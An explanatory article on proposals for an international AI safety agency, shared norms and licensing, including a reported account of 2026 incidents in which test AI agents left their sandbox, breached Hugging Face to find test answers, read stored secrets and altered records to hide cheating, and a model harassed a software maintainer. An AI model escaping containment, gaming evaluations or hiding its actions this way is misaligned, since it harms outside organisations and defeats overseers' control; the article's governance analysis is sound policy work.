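# Proposals for an International AI Safety Agency, Shared Norms and Cooperation on AI Accidents

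## What an international AI safety body would be asked to do

Proposals for an international AI safety body would have governments supervise the risks of artificial intelligence together. They range from a treaty organisation with inspectors to a loose network of national testing institutes. The most ambitious take the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) as their model. Most proposals focus on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and on AI agents, which carry out tasks by taking actions on computers. As of December 2026, no worldwide body has the power to inspect an AI developer or stop the release of a model. People who disagree about whether an international body should exist often have different jobs in mind for it.

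### Why national rules fall short

Suppose a company trains an AI model in one country and rents servers for it in a second. A customer's AI agent, running on those servers, then damages a hospital's computers in a third. The first country's regulator can require tests before the model is released, but it has little reason to monitor hospitals abroad. The second country can order the data centre to switch off the servers, but its officials may not know what runs on them. The third country has the victim and the evidence, but may have no one within its jurisdiction to question.

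*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), a paper by researchers from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and several universities, concluded that national regulation may fail to manage the risks of AI even inside the state that passes it, because AI products and accidents both cross borders. The paper's second reason is rivalry between states. Governments expect strategic gains from moving fast, and opponents of regulation already appeal to national competitiveness, so a state that regulates alone may fear falling behind.

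In *Should AI Be Organized?* (Völkerrechtsblog, 2026), Jianyun Huang, an international lawyer at Sun Yat-sen University in China, writes that when AI is left to national law, developers gravitate to the jurisdiction with the weakest rules, multinational companies face conflicting requirements, and some conduct falls into gaps between national laws. The first claim reads more like a prediction than an observation, since Huang names no developer that moved abroad to escape a safety law.

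These tasks may not require a new organisation. *International AI Institutions*, a 2023 literature review by Maas and Villalobos for the Institute for Law & AI, describes three alternatives. A state or bloc with a large market can adopt rules that have effects abroad, either through export controls on chips or because foreign companies find it simpler to follow its rules everywhere (the "Brussels Effect", named after the European Union's influence on other countries' law). States can apply existing international law, much of which covers conduct regardless of the technology involved. They can also extend the mandates of existing bodies. The review focuses on new institutions, but warns that states have recently tended to extend old ones instead. On the Brussels Effect, Huang observes that the European Union's AI Act has not yet had the influence abroad that its supporters hoped for.

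### "Robot alienation" and loss of control

International cooperation on AI safety has been part of Chinese state policy since July 2017, when the State Council, China's cabinet, issued its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan. The plan was mainly an industrial strategy. *The Chinese approach to artificial intelligence* (Roberts, Cowls and colleagues, 2020) summarises its aims as world leadership in AI by 2030 and an industry worth a trillion yuan, about 150 billion dollars. But in a passage on law and ethics, translated in DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), the State Council also promised to take an active part in the global governance of AI, strengthen the study of shared international problems "such as robot alienation and safety supervision", and deepen cooperation on AI laws and international rules. Safety supervision here means oversight of AI developers and systems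 by a public authority, through testing, reporting, inspection or licensing.

In another chapter, the State Council called for establishing "international AI organizations" that would write standards jointly. The original could also mean a single organisation, because Chinese nouns do not mark the plural. Even if it does, the surrounding sentences concern foreign acquisitions and overseas research centres, so it would be a stretch to read the passage as a plan for the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which China launched in 2026.

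The odd word "alienation" translates the Chinese term 异化 (*yihua*), which joins the characters for "different" and "change". It is also the standard translation of Marx's alienation, in which the things people make come to dominate them. Chinese scholars still use the term in Marx's sense when they write about AI. Chen (2025), in *AI 时代的数智治理*, an article on governance in the age of AI, recalls how the early industrial revolution turned people into appendages of their machines, and sees a new form of the same condition today. Xu (2022), in *马克思“机器论片段”视域下人工智能技术的地方性治理*, approaches AI through Marx's "Fragment on Machines" and looks to institutional reform for a remedy.

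When "alienation" applies to the robot rather than the worker, it means that the machine becomes foreign to its makers and turns against them or escapes their control. The State Council probably meant this, since the phrase appears next to safety supervision, but the sentence doesn't define it. The expression is still in use. In *物物而不物於物*, Lu (2025) writes of "AI alienation" (人工智能異化) and looks for an early warning of it in the Daoist classic *Zhuangzi*.

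It is hard to tell how much worry lay behind the phrase in 2017. Researchers at the Carnegie Endowment (2024), a think tank in Washington, note that when Chinese leaders spoke for years of keeping AI "safe/secure, reliable and controllable", the context suggested national security and sovereign control over the technology more than the systems' technical safety. They find the first hint of frontier-safety concerns in Chinese policy only in September 2021, in a set of ethical norms from an expert committee of the science ministry. If they are right, the line about robots was closer to a passing remark than a programme.

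The term 失控 (*shikong*), "loss of control", now appears more often in Chinese official documents. Li Qiang, a scholar of military law, found no established definition of it for AI in the Chinese literature, and proposed one in Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025). Under his definition, people have lost control of an AI system if either it does not operate according to the objectives they intended or they cannot effectively oversee its operation and intervene in it. Li started from China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, which describes a hypothetical AI that acquires outside resources, copies itself, develops self-awareness and competes with humanity for control.

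The two terms overlap, but AI alienation can include a slow social change in which every machine works exactly as its designers wished and people still end up serving the machines. Loss of control is a much better basis for a rule because it is a failure that an inspector could at least try to establish, by asking what the operators wanted the system to do and whether they could have stopped it. The term is also broader in Chinese usage than in English, since Li's glossary entry includes terrorists obtaining weapons knowledge from a model, which English-language writers usually class as misuse.

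### The jobs

Ho and colleagues list eight functions an international body could perform, and Maas and Villalobos sort the proposals into seven institutional models. Six jobs cover most of both lists.

| Job | What it would involve for AI | A body with a similar job in another field |
|---|---|---|
| Build scientific consensus | Assess the evidence on capabilities and risks for governments | Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) |
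| Set standards | Write common safety rules and help national regulators apply them | International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) |
| Test models | Run evaluations for dangerous capabilities, or make national results comparable | European Monitoring and Evaluation Programme, for air pollution |
| Verify compliance | Check companies' reports, national regulators or data centres | IAEA, for nuclear material |
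| Respond to emergencies | Receive warnings, alert other states and coordinate a response | World Health Organization, for epidemics |
| Spread benefits | Give poorer countries access to models, computing power and training | Gavi, the Vaccine Alliance |

Building scientific consensus may be harder for an AI body than it was for the IPCC, even though it looks like the easiest job because it binds nobody. The IPCC had a mature science to summarise. For the assessment that Ho and colleagues cite, 234 scientists from 66 states drew on 14,000 papers. Under the IPCC's procedure, government representatives also approve key documents line by line. Research on advanced AI was far thinner in 2023, and the subject changes too fast for such a procedure to keep up. Maas and Villalobos also record the objection that the IPCC followed almost two decades of multilateral assessments.

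Aviation offers a precedent for setting international standards with little force. Huang explains that under Article 38 of the Chicago Convention, a state that departs from an ICAO standard only has to notify the organisation, and that states keep complying because their peers can see any departures. But states also bar flights from jurisdictions that lack ICAO certification, and Ho and colleagues suggest that they could restrict AI imports on the same principle. Speed is a problem here too, because international standard-setting is slow and a model can go from the frontier to general availability within a year.

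Testing has no close equivalent among existing international bodies. The pollution programme in the table measures pollution that crosses borders, and is comparable only in that states need measurements they all trust. National AI safety institutes, which are government bodies, already test advanced models. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) calls them perhaps the first institutional form of AI governance that several governments adopted in a similar shape, and gives the British institute's budget as £100 million until 2030. An international tester would need access to the models, and how much access depends on the test. Ho and colleagues point out that evaluators can look for dangerous behaviour through the same interface that customers use, whereas researchers who study a model's inner workings need its weights. These are the learned numbers that make up the model,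 so anyone who copies them has the product.

Verification can be more or less intrusive. In the mildest form, states report on themselves, as they do under the Paris Agreement on climate. The Financial Action Task Force, which combats money laundering, goes further and reviews whether each jurisdiction has adopted good rules. Inspecting data centres would be more intrusive still, and Ho and colleagues expect agreement to become harder as intrusiveness increases.

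Precedents for an international body that responds to emergencies include the World Health Organization's power to declare an international public health emergency and the 1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident. Maas and Villalobos found few proposals for an AI body with this role in 2023, three years before the accidents in which AI agents reached other people's systems. They also questioned whether the approach could work, since states might coordinate far too slowly to contain a dangerous system already in use.

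These proposals include benefit-sharing for two reasons. The first is development. Gavi funds vaccines for low-income countries and negotiates bulk contracts for them, and an AI counterpart could do the same for access to models. The second is bargaining, since access could reward states that accept safety rules. The vaccine comparison is imperfect because a powerful general-purpose model may be easier to turn into a weapon than a vaccine is. The IAEA's nuclear fuel bank, which supplies fuel on conditions, is a closer parallel. Ho and colleagues doubt that access alone would do much for countries short of infrastructure and trained people. They also consider a joint safety research laboratory modelled on CERN, the particle physics centre, but worry that it would draw researchers away from the companies whose models most need their work.

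The tasks an international AI body needs to perform depend on the problem it is meant to solve. In Ho and colleagues' scheme, a body meant to harmonise regulation has to set standards and support their use, but it doesn't need to monitor anyone. A body meant to restrain rivalry between states has to monitor compliance and control inputs such as chips, and setting standards is not one of its tasks. Two diplomats who both endorse "an international AI body" can therefore want institutions with almost nothing in common.

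### Treaties, framework conventions, agencies and norms

The proposals also differ in legal form. A treaty is a written agreement that binds the states that join it, and it need not create an organisation. Maas and Villalobos note that some treaties work only by settling what states expect of one another.

A framework convention is a treaty that sets out general duties, creates institutions and leaves detailed obligations to later protocols. States used this approach to protect the ozone layer, first with the Vienna Convention of 1985 and then with the Montreal Protocol, which set the limits. Huang favours the form for AI because obligations can grow as consensus does. But that growth is not guaranteed. The Council of Europe concluded a framework convention on AI and human rights in September 2024. In August 2026, Magliveras, a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean,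 counted signatures from fewer than half of the eligible states and no ratifications.

An agency is an organisation that can act. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2020), by the legal scholar Olivia Erdélyi and the computer scientist Judy Goldsmith, defines an intergovernmental organisation as one that is established by an international agreement, has at least three members (sometimes two), and has at least one organ with a will distinct from that of the members. The last condition separates an agency from a regular meeting of governments. A norm is a shared expectation of conduct without legal force, such as the recommendation on AI that the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) adopted in 2019.

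Erdélyi and Goldsmith classify rules more finely than "binding" or "non-binding". They use a scheme from the political scientists Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal, based on how precise a rule is, how strongly it obliges the parties, and whether they let someone else interpret and apply it. Hard law scores high on all three, and weakness on any one makes a rule softer. A treaty that only obliges states to "promote safe AI" might therefore change less than a precise voluntary test that large customers insist on.

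Erdélyi and Goldsmith were also among the first to propose an international AI organisation, in a 2018 version of the same paper, when they found virtually no discussion of how to design one. They saw a case for binding commitments and, in the long run, strong collective enforcement, because violations would be hard to detect and the temptation to cheat would be high. But nobody could foresee what would need regulating, and states guard their secrets and freedom of action where a technology has military uses. They therefore recommended starting informally, with a forum in a neutral country that would issue guidelines and standards. The forum might later become more formal, as the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade did when it grew into the World Trade Organization.

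By 2020 the OECD and UNESCO had begun work on AI, and the two authors thought creating another body would be counterproductive if an existing one could take the role. They did not specify what would trigger the move from voluntary rules to binding ones. Without such a trigger, the voluntary stage could last through the period when, by their account, states have the most reason to cheat.

### Five positions

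Governments, scientists and companies have since taken five positions. Some want a new agency with legal power to inspect AI developers and data centres. Others would build on the United Nations, which already has a scientific panel and a regular intergovernmental dialogue on AI. China promotes WAICO, a new treaty organisation open to all states and meant to address the risks of AI and share its benefits. A fourth group prefers common norms and comparable tests, with national institutes doing the work and no new authority above them. The United States government holds that no global authority should govern AI.

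## The 2026 accidents in which AI agents reached other people's systems

In July 2026 the American AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that agents they were testing had broken into other organisations' computers. OpenAI considers its case the first known unauthorised attack by a group of AI agents. Since then, people debating an international body have been able to cite real accidents.

### The breach of Hugging Face

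Hugging Face runs a platform where developers publish and download AI models and datasets. The agents that broke into it ran on two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype that OpenAI (2026) later said it never intended to release. OpenAI was measuring how well the models could find and exploit security flaws. It had switched off the usual safeguards against hacking so that the scores would reflect the models' full ability, and relied on an isolated test environment to keep them off the internet. The agents got out and looked for the answers to the test, which they guessed Hugging Face might be storing.

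The first signs came two months earlier. According to the technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August, agents in training began leaving each other notes in a shared software tool in mid-May, and by 26 May some had reached the internet through it. An internal team noticed at about that time. On 27 June a monitoring alert led staff to agents exchanging messages through the same tool during the hacking test, but the staff on call let the test continue. On 4 July the agents' activity overloaded the tool and it failed. OpenAI repaired it, reported a flaw to its maker and restarted the tests on 7 July. The company believed it had fixed the problem, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026), but the agents found another way out on 8 July.

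Between 11 and 13 July, the agents broke into part of Hugging Face's production systems. They ran code on 41 servers, took full control of at least one, and copied four private code repositories, credentials and some internal data. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* that much of this took less than 13 hours. Inside OpenAI, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the June alert. They also used four accounts on four other online services.

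Hugging Face discovered the intrusion itself. On 16 July, its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) told the public that an autonomous AI system had carried out the attack, but Hugging Face didn't know whose system it was. It had also reported the attack to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI got in touch the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July, an internal alert prompted OpenAI to look into its agents' behaviour. The next day, its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had saved and warned the company. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of those credentials and that its own investigation had turned up the name of an OpenAI server. OpenAI told the public on 21 July, about eight weeks after its staff first saw agents reach the internet.

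It is less clear when governments heard from OpenAI. The company's account of its initial response describes contacts with Hugging Face, the toolmaker and outside advisers, but mentions no government. By 31 July, officials of the European Commission, the EU's executive, were in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Foo's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*.

OpenAI stopped the test, removed the shared tool from its research environment and restricted the agents' network access. On 25 July it halted all training and use of the prototype. Its longer-term plan covers containment, monitoring, training and incident response. The company found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their environment, and that cheating had become more common as training went on. The automatic review system in its commercial products would have flagged many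 of the dangerous actions, but it was not running during the test.

The episodes of May and June were near misses, events that could have become serious incidents but did not. OpenAI concedes that "some early signals" could have triggered an earlier response. Its staff had the information but did not recognise what it meant. In early July, the leaders responsible for detecting incidents still did not know that the agents had built themselves a message board.

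### Anthropic's disclosures and a British test

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search its own records. *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies*, a news article of uncertain origin, gives the most detailed figures. It reports that Anthropic began reviewing 141,006 cybersecurity test runs on 23 July and found six problematic ones, or about one in 23,500, in three separate incidents. The agents had gained access to three outside organisations. The earliest of these runs dated from April, and Anthropic apparently missed it for three months. The company suspended all its cybersecurity tests when the review began.

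The UK government's AI Security Institute also had an accident that month, while testing Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 with internet access on and cybersecurity safeguards off. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the person who maintained it. The institute says no harm resulted. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) describes the institute's replays of the scenario. Telling the model that its target was a real person with no connection to the test did not make it attack less often, even though it often said, when asked separately, that such an attack would be harmful. Newer Claude models attacked less, but they also said more often that they were being tested, so their better behaviour may not carry over to real work. Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty" in its own assessment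 that month.

The British case complicates proposals for an international body to test dangerous models. An official tester has the same reasons as a company to switch off safeguards, and its tests can harm outsiders in the same way. Such a body would need strict rules for its own laboratories.

### The UN panel's three conditions

The first UN assessment of the Hugging Face breach was a thematic brief published on 21 September 2026 by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts set up by the General Assembly. The panel defines loss of control as a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. In its press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026*, co-chair Yoshua Bengio names three conditions that together could make people lose control of an AI system. The system's goal is misaligned,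 meaning that it differs from what people intended, the system is capable enough to pursue that goal, and its environment does not stop it. He says all three were present in the breach.

OpenAI's findings support this. The agents' goal was misaligned because they sought the answers, while OpenAI wanted them to solve the problems. They were capable enough to find previously unknown security flaws and to coordinate on a large scale. Global Issues' *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026) gives the panel's figures of about 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages and files. The environment allowed the accident because many agents shared a tool and a password, the product safeguards were off, and people let the test continue after an alert. The panel's immediate lesson is that basic cybersecurity practices were overlooked. Its more serious concern is that current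 training can produce agents that knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they do.

Headlines in July described the agent as "rogue", which some experts disputed. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack*, quotes Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity specialist at the University of Surrey, who said that the agent had not gone rogue but had done what it was asked to do, and cheated. The panel's argument doesn't depend on the agent having rebelled, since a goal counts as misaligned if it conflicts with what people intended. A month after Woodward spoke, OpenAI reported that its models had sometimes tried to erase or alter records to hide their cheating from automated graders, though it found little evidence that they had tried to deceive human reviewers.

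In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) argue that the panel treated a failure of corporate oversight as a technical mystery and neglected corporate liability, which they regard as a proven remedy. The dates largely support them, because OpenAI's staff could have stopped the test in June. But poor oversight does not explain why the agents attacked, or why models from a second company did something similar.

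This incident was a loss of control under the definition that Li Qiang proposed for Chinese usage, because the agents were not pursuing the objectives their operators intended. Under the panel's definition, whether it was one depends on how the word "reliably" is interpreted. OpenAI stopped the agents once it understood what was happening, but an earlier repair had contained them for only a day or two. The panel says that stopping this incident does not guarantee that people can control more capable agents, and it does not estimate how likely a severe loss of control is or how soon it might happen.

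### How far the accidents crossed borders

Despite its fame, the Hugging Face breach is a fairly weak example of a cross-border accident. OpenAI is based in San Francisco and Hugging Face in New York, so American courts and agencies could deal with the main dispute without a treaty. A clearer case surfaced around the start of September, in which OpenAI's models were involved in a hacking incident at a German website, according to MLex (2026).

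The attack could have done much more harm abroad. People around the world download models from Hugging Face and run them on their own machines, so an intruder who altered those files could have reached users in many countries. Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with its public models or datasets. Constantin's earlier article, *OpenAI Hugging Face hack* (2026), reports that researchers considered the attack noisy and stoppable. A quieter attack on a less capable victim might have gone unnoticed for much longer.

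On its page for the brief *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, the panel argues for cooperation on different grounds, saying that no single organisation or country sees enough incidents to identify every emerging pattern. Anthropic's review is good evidence for this, because the company had the records of its own accidents but went through them only after a competitor's public announcement. If one announcement could prompt that review, a regular exchange of incident reports would probably uncover more. Such an exchange would not require a powerful agency. The panel makes no recommendations, but offers practices from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity as options.

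These cases don't show how a state or company would behave if it had more to hide. The known harm was limited and the developers came forward, although OpenAI did so five days after its victim had made the incident public and gone to law enforcement. Anthropic's disclosure is better evidence of willingness to report, because the company reported intrusions it had found in its own search. Accidents that a developer never noticed or kept quiet about would not appear in this record.

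### The European Commission's inquiries

The EU's AI Act requires companies that develop the most powerful AI models to examine what harm those models could do and take steps to limit it. The Commission gained the power to enforce those duties on 2 August 2026, twelve days after OpenAI's disclosure, and Fortune (2026) reported that the Commission counted "loss of control" among the risks covered. The law also applies to American developers. Elisabetta Righini, a partner at the law firm Sidley Austin quoted by The Next Web, points out that the Commission can fine a company just for refusing an information request or blocking an evaluation.

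By 26 August the European Commission had sent information requests to more than 30 AI companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. Borak's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026) links the requests to hacking incidents involving models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. On 9 October the AI Act's scientific panel held a special meeting on loss-of-control incidents, according to the Commission. Five days later, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. Both companies had handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office, which enforces the rules on such models, judged the documents insufficient, according to Constantin's *'AI must remain under human direction'* (2026). Officials wanted to know, among other things, whether the companies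 run their models in environments the models cannot break out of.

Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 6 December 2026) says the investigations could open that month or slip to January. A spokesperson said that the Commission had so far only sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. The Commission can fine a company up to 3 per cent of its yearly sales. In the United States, Law360's *OpenAI Faces Senate Probe Into Hugging Face Breach* reports that members of a Senate subcommittee have written to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with questions about the breach.

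The companies' best defence may be that the Act does not apply to research, testing and development of models that are not yet on the market. This exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but the Act does not specify what happens when a model escapes from a contained test into the real world. The defence is strongest for OpenAI's prototype, which took most of the actions in the Hugging Face accident and was never meant for sale.

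The Commission told MLex that a company's internal use of a model might count as placing it on the market, and that it would judge each incident separately. Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, replied that this was not enough for legal certainty. If the exemption does cover such escapes, he said, the law needs updating. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, argued that nobody can read the Act as creating a "regulatory black hole" for an experimental agent that escapes. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the Commission could also treat the incidents as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

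The problem with a broad exemption is that the Act would govern a model that customers use behind safeguards, but not a more capable one that attacks someone else's servers with its safeguards off. The Commission's reading has the opposite problem, because if every internal use puts a model on the market, the exemption would cover very little. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, nevertheless said on 9 October that the existing rules were adequate for rogue agents, according to The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026).

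## The case for an agency with power to inspect

The European Commission now faces an argument over whether its powers cover a prototype that nobody sold. An agency that could examine models during training would avoid that argument. The usual model for such an agency is the IAEA, whose inspectors do a narrower job than the comparison suggests, and this affects how much of their method could work for AI.

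### How nuclear safeguards work

The IAEA dates from 1957, but most of its inspection powers rest on the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. States that join the treaty without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire any and agree to let the agency check. In nuclear law, "safeguards" are the accounting and inspections that show whether anyone has diverted material to weapons, whereas in AI the word usually means measures that prevent misuse or loss of control.

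A state first declares its nuclear material and the design of the plants that hold it, and then reports later changes. The agency treats these reports as accounts. A plant that started the year with 500 kilograms, received 100 and shipped 80 should hold 520. If the plant measures its stock and finds only 519.5, half a kilogram is "material unaccounted for":

opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock = material unaccounted for

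Small gaps are normal, because measurements are imperfect and material clings to pipes. The agency worries when a gap is too large for these causes to explain. It judges gaps against the "significant quantity", roughly the amount from which a state might be able to make a bomb, which is 8 kilograms for plutonium.

Inspectors then check the accounts by comparing the plant's records with the state's reports, counting and weighing containers, and taking samples. Between visits, seals and cameras show whether anyone has moved the material. The schedule depends on how quickly a state could turn the material into a weapon. The agency aims to detect the diversion of separated plutonium within about a month, and of low-enriched uranium within a year.

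Inspectors who only check a state's accounts cannot find a plant that the state never declared. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme alongside its declared facilities. The IAEA responded in 1997 with the Additional Protocol, which is voluntary. States that accept it must also declare activities such as uranium mining and centrifuge manufacture. They must let inspectors visit more places at short notice and collect dust that may carry traces of hidden work.

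In the last step, which is political, the inspectors' findings go through the Director General to the 35-state Board of Governors. If the Board finds that a state has broken its obligations, it can demand a remedy and report the case to the UN Security Council. The IAEA can withdraw its own assistance but must leave sanctions to the Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto them.

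### The same steps applied to AI

In the AI version, large clusters of specialised chips take the place of nuclear material, and training runs that of enrichment. Enrichment makes uranium usable in a reactor or, if it continues far enough, in a bomb.

| Step | Nuclear safeguards | A possible AI counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Declare | Stocks of material and plant designs | Chip clusters, their owners and planned training runs |
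| Check the accounts | Compare stocks with receipts and shipments | Compare chip makers' sales with the chips in data centres |
| Inspect | Weigh and sample material, install seals and cameras | Count chips, examine training records, test models |
| Look for hidden activity | Dust samples, visits at short notice | Power use, smuggling investigations, whistleblowers |
| Judge | Board of Governors | A board of member states |
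| Enforce | Security Council | Sanctions, or a ban on chip sales |

The IAEA's accounting depends on matter not multiplying, so a kilogram missing from one plant must be somewhere else. The same method works for chips but not for models, because copying a model's weights leaves the original in place and a stocktake would show no loss. An AI agency would therefore have to do most of its work before and during training, or monitor the large data centres that a copied model needs to serve many users or run many agents.

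Counting chips also does not show what they computed. Inspectors would have to compare the declared training runs with the total computation the chips could have done, and whether they could do that reliably is a separate technical question.

### OpenAI's proposal and its successors

The best-known proposal came from OpenAI, a company that such an agency would regulate. *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), by Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, predicted that the world would eventually need "something like an IAEA" for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The agency would oversee any project above a threshold of capability or of resources such as computing power. It could inspect systems, require audits, test whether systems met safety standards, and restrict how widely companies deployed them. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever thought that tracking computing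 power and energy use might make this oversight practical.

They would also limit the agency to threats to humanity's survival and leave other questions, such as what an AI may say, to individual countries. Models below the threshold would need neither licences nor audits. Companies would begin by voluntarily adopting parts of what the agency might one day require, and individual countries would then make them law. The plan dates from six months after the release of ChatGPT, when OpenAI considered the risks of existing systems comparable to those of other internet technologies, so it is poor evidence of what the company would accept today.

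In the same month, The Elders, a group of former leaders founded by Nelson Mandela, called for an international AI safety body. Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland who then chaired the group, compared the arrival of AI to the start of the nuclear age in 1945. A year later, after an AI summit in Seoul, she welcomed the new commitments but objected that they were still voluntary (*Mary Robinson reaffirms The Elders' call for global governance of AI*). In September 2026, Robinson and Ahmet Üzümcü, a former head of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), argued in *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* that states have governed global risks before, from nuclear weapons to infectious diseases, and must now do the same for AI.

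The case for an agency with power to inspect is democratic as well as technical. *We can't wait for an AI crisis before taking action*, an article from the National University of Singapore, criticizes many leading AI companies for asking for trust while resisting outside scrutiny and liability. It concludes that voluntary commitments cannot replace public authority, and calls for a blueprint for an International Artificial Intelligence Agency. It also argues that global governance should spread the benefits of AI, which would give poorer states a reason to join.

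In September 2026, Ivonne A-Baki, one of eight candidates to succeed António Guterres as UN Secretary-General, called for AI to be regulated like nuclear weapons (AFP, *Candidate for UN chief calls for AI regulation akin to nuclear weapons*, 2026). A-Baki, an Ecuadorian and Lebanese diplomat nominated by Tonga, thought that protecting humanity required an agreement between the United States and China, according to Lrytas' *Kandidatė į JT vadoves* (2026), a Lithuanian report of her interview. She gave no details of an inspectorate. Her comparison is closer to arms control, in which rival powers negotiate limits, than to the agency that inspects civilian reactors.

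### Licensing before training

Bengio, the UN panel's co-chair, made more specific demands at a Security Council meeting on 23 September 2026. France had convened the meeting, the Council's first specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, according to *Yoshua Bengio urges UN Security Council to license frontier AI* (Stanciuc, 2026). In *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*, he proposed that developers be required to convince independent experts that a system is safe to train and safe to deploy. Developers would also need liability insurance and would have to report all security incidents. Companies that host frontier systems would share the duty to prove to the public that the systems are not dangerous.

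The Hugging Face breach supports requiring a check before training, which is the unusual part of the proposal. Some of OpenAI's agents first reached the internet in May, while they were still in training, so a licence that applied only to deployment would have come too late.

Bengio compared his scheme to those for medicine, aviation and nuclear energy, where national regulators do most of the licensing. The IAEA publishes safety standards for reactors, but its safeguards inspectors look for missing nuclear material, so a reactor could pass all their inspections and still be unsafe. The handful of states that host frontier developers could therefore begin licensing without a new agency. Bengio wanted international agreements to support the system and a common definition of AI incidents, but he named no body to issue the licences. OpenAI's 2023 plan called for a more ambitious institution,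 an agency that would both watch for secret projects and judge whether declared ones were safe. No single nuclear body does both with binding force.

Deciding what would count as proof is harder. Bengio told the Council that the companies have "no convincing technical solutions" to the risks they admit. If he is right, no developer could honestly pass his test today. A strict licensing law would then halt frontier work until someone found a solution, while a lenient one would let regulators approve systems on evidence that nobody finds convincing. Bengio would presumably accept the halt, since he thinks the companies could slow down if they chose to, but it makes licensing a much bigger step than the comparison with aviation implies. Aviation regulators can rely on a long record of tests and crashes.

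### Red lines

Governments might find it easier to agree on a few prohibitions than on a general standard of safety. In September 2025 the Nobel peace laureate Maria Ressa announced the Global Call for AI Red Lines at the UN, with the support of more than 200 prominent people and 70 organisations. The signatories, who included Robinson, Üzümcü and Bengio, asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on uses and behaviours of AI that are too dangerous to permit anywhere, and to enforce the bans. According to Newser's *Nobel Laureates Demand 'Red Lines' on AI*, the letter left the exact rules to negotiators, who might consider autonomous weapons, AI in nuclear warfare, and systems that copy themselves.

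This vagueness helped gather signatures, but the examples would need very different kinds of enforcement. Governments control whether AI is allowed to launch nuclear weapons, whereas a model might replicate itself against its developer's wishes. A ban on self-replication would therefore have to specify how much testing a developer must do, or no one could call a violation negligent.

The campaign cites the prohibition of biological weapons as a precedent, and that history is a good argument for inspectors. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspection body, and the Soviet Union ran a vast secret weapons programme for years after joining. Red lines for AI could fail in the same way if states agreed on the bans but put off deciding who checks compliance.

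The deadline has nearly passed. The UN's human rights chief, Volker Türk, called for agreed red lines on 7 September 2026 (Stanciuc, *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*, 2026). On 24 November, Guterres was still urging states to agree on common baselines for frontier systems and to work towards a framework with "credible and independent oversight" (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026).

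### A treaty to prevent superintelligence

Some campaigners want to prohibit superintelligence. Andrea Miotti, who heads the campaign group ControlAI, argues in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (2026) that no country has an interest in building AI that could wipe out humanity. The most detailed plan for a ban is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

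Their draft treaty relies on compute thresholds, which are amounts of training computation above which a rule applies. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations and monitor those between 10²² and 10²⁴. The ban would start at a tenth of the level at which the EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk, and would rule out new models at scales that companies passed years ago. People could keep using existing models that are safe.

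The draft would also require monitoring of any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips. A group that stayed just below this threshold could hide a small training run but would struggle to hide a forbidden one, because the forbidden run would take years. An H100 can do roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second in training, so 16 of them would need about five years to reach the 10²⁴ limit, while 100,000 would need about seven hours.

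Better algorithms could undermine this calculation by achieving the same result with less computation. Scher and colleagues therefore want to ban research that advances towards superintelligence or makes the treaty harder to verify. This is probably the most intrusive part of the plan, because inspectors would have to find out about research through interviews, informants and surveillance of researchers rather than by counting chips. A government could easily abuse such powers.

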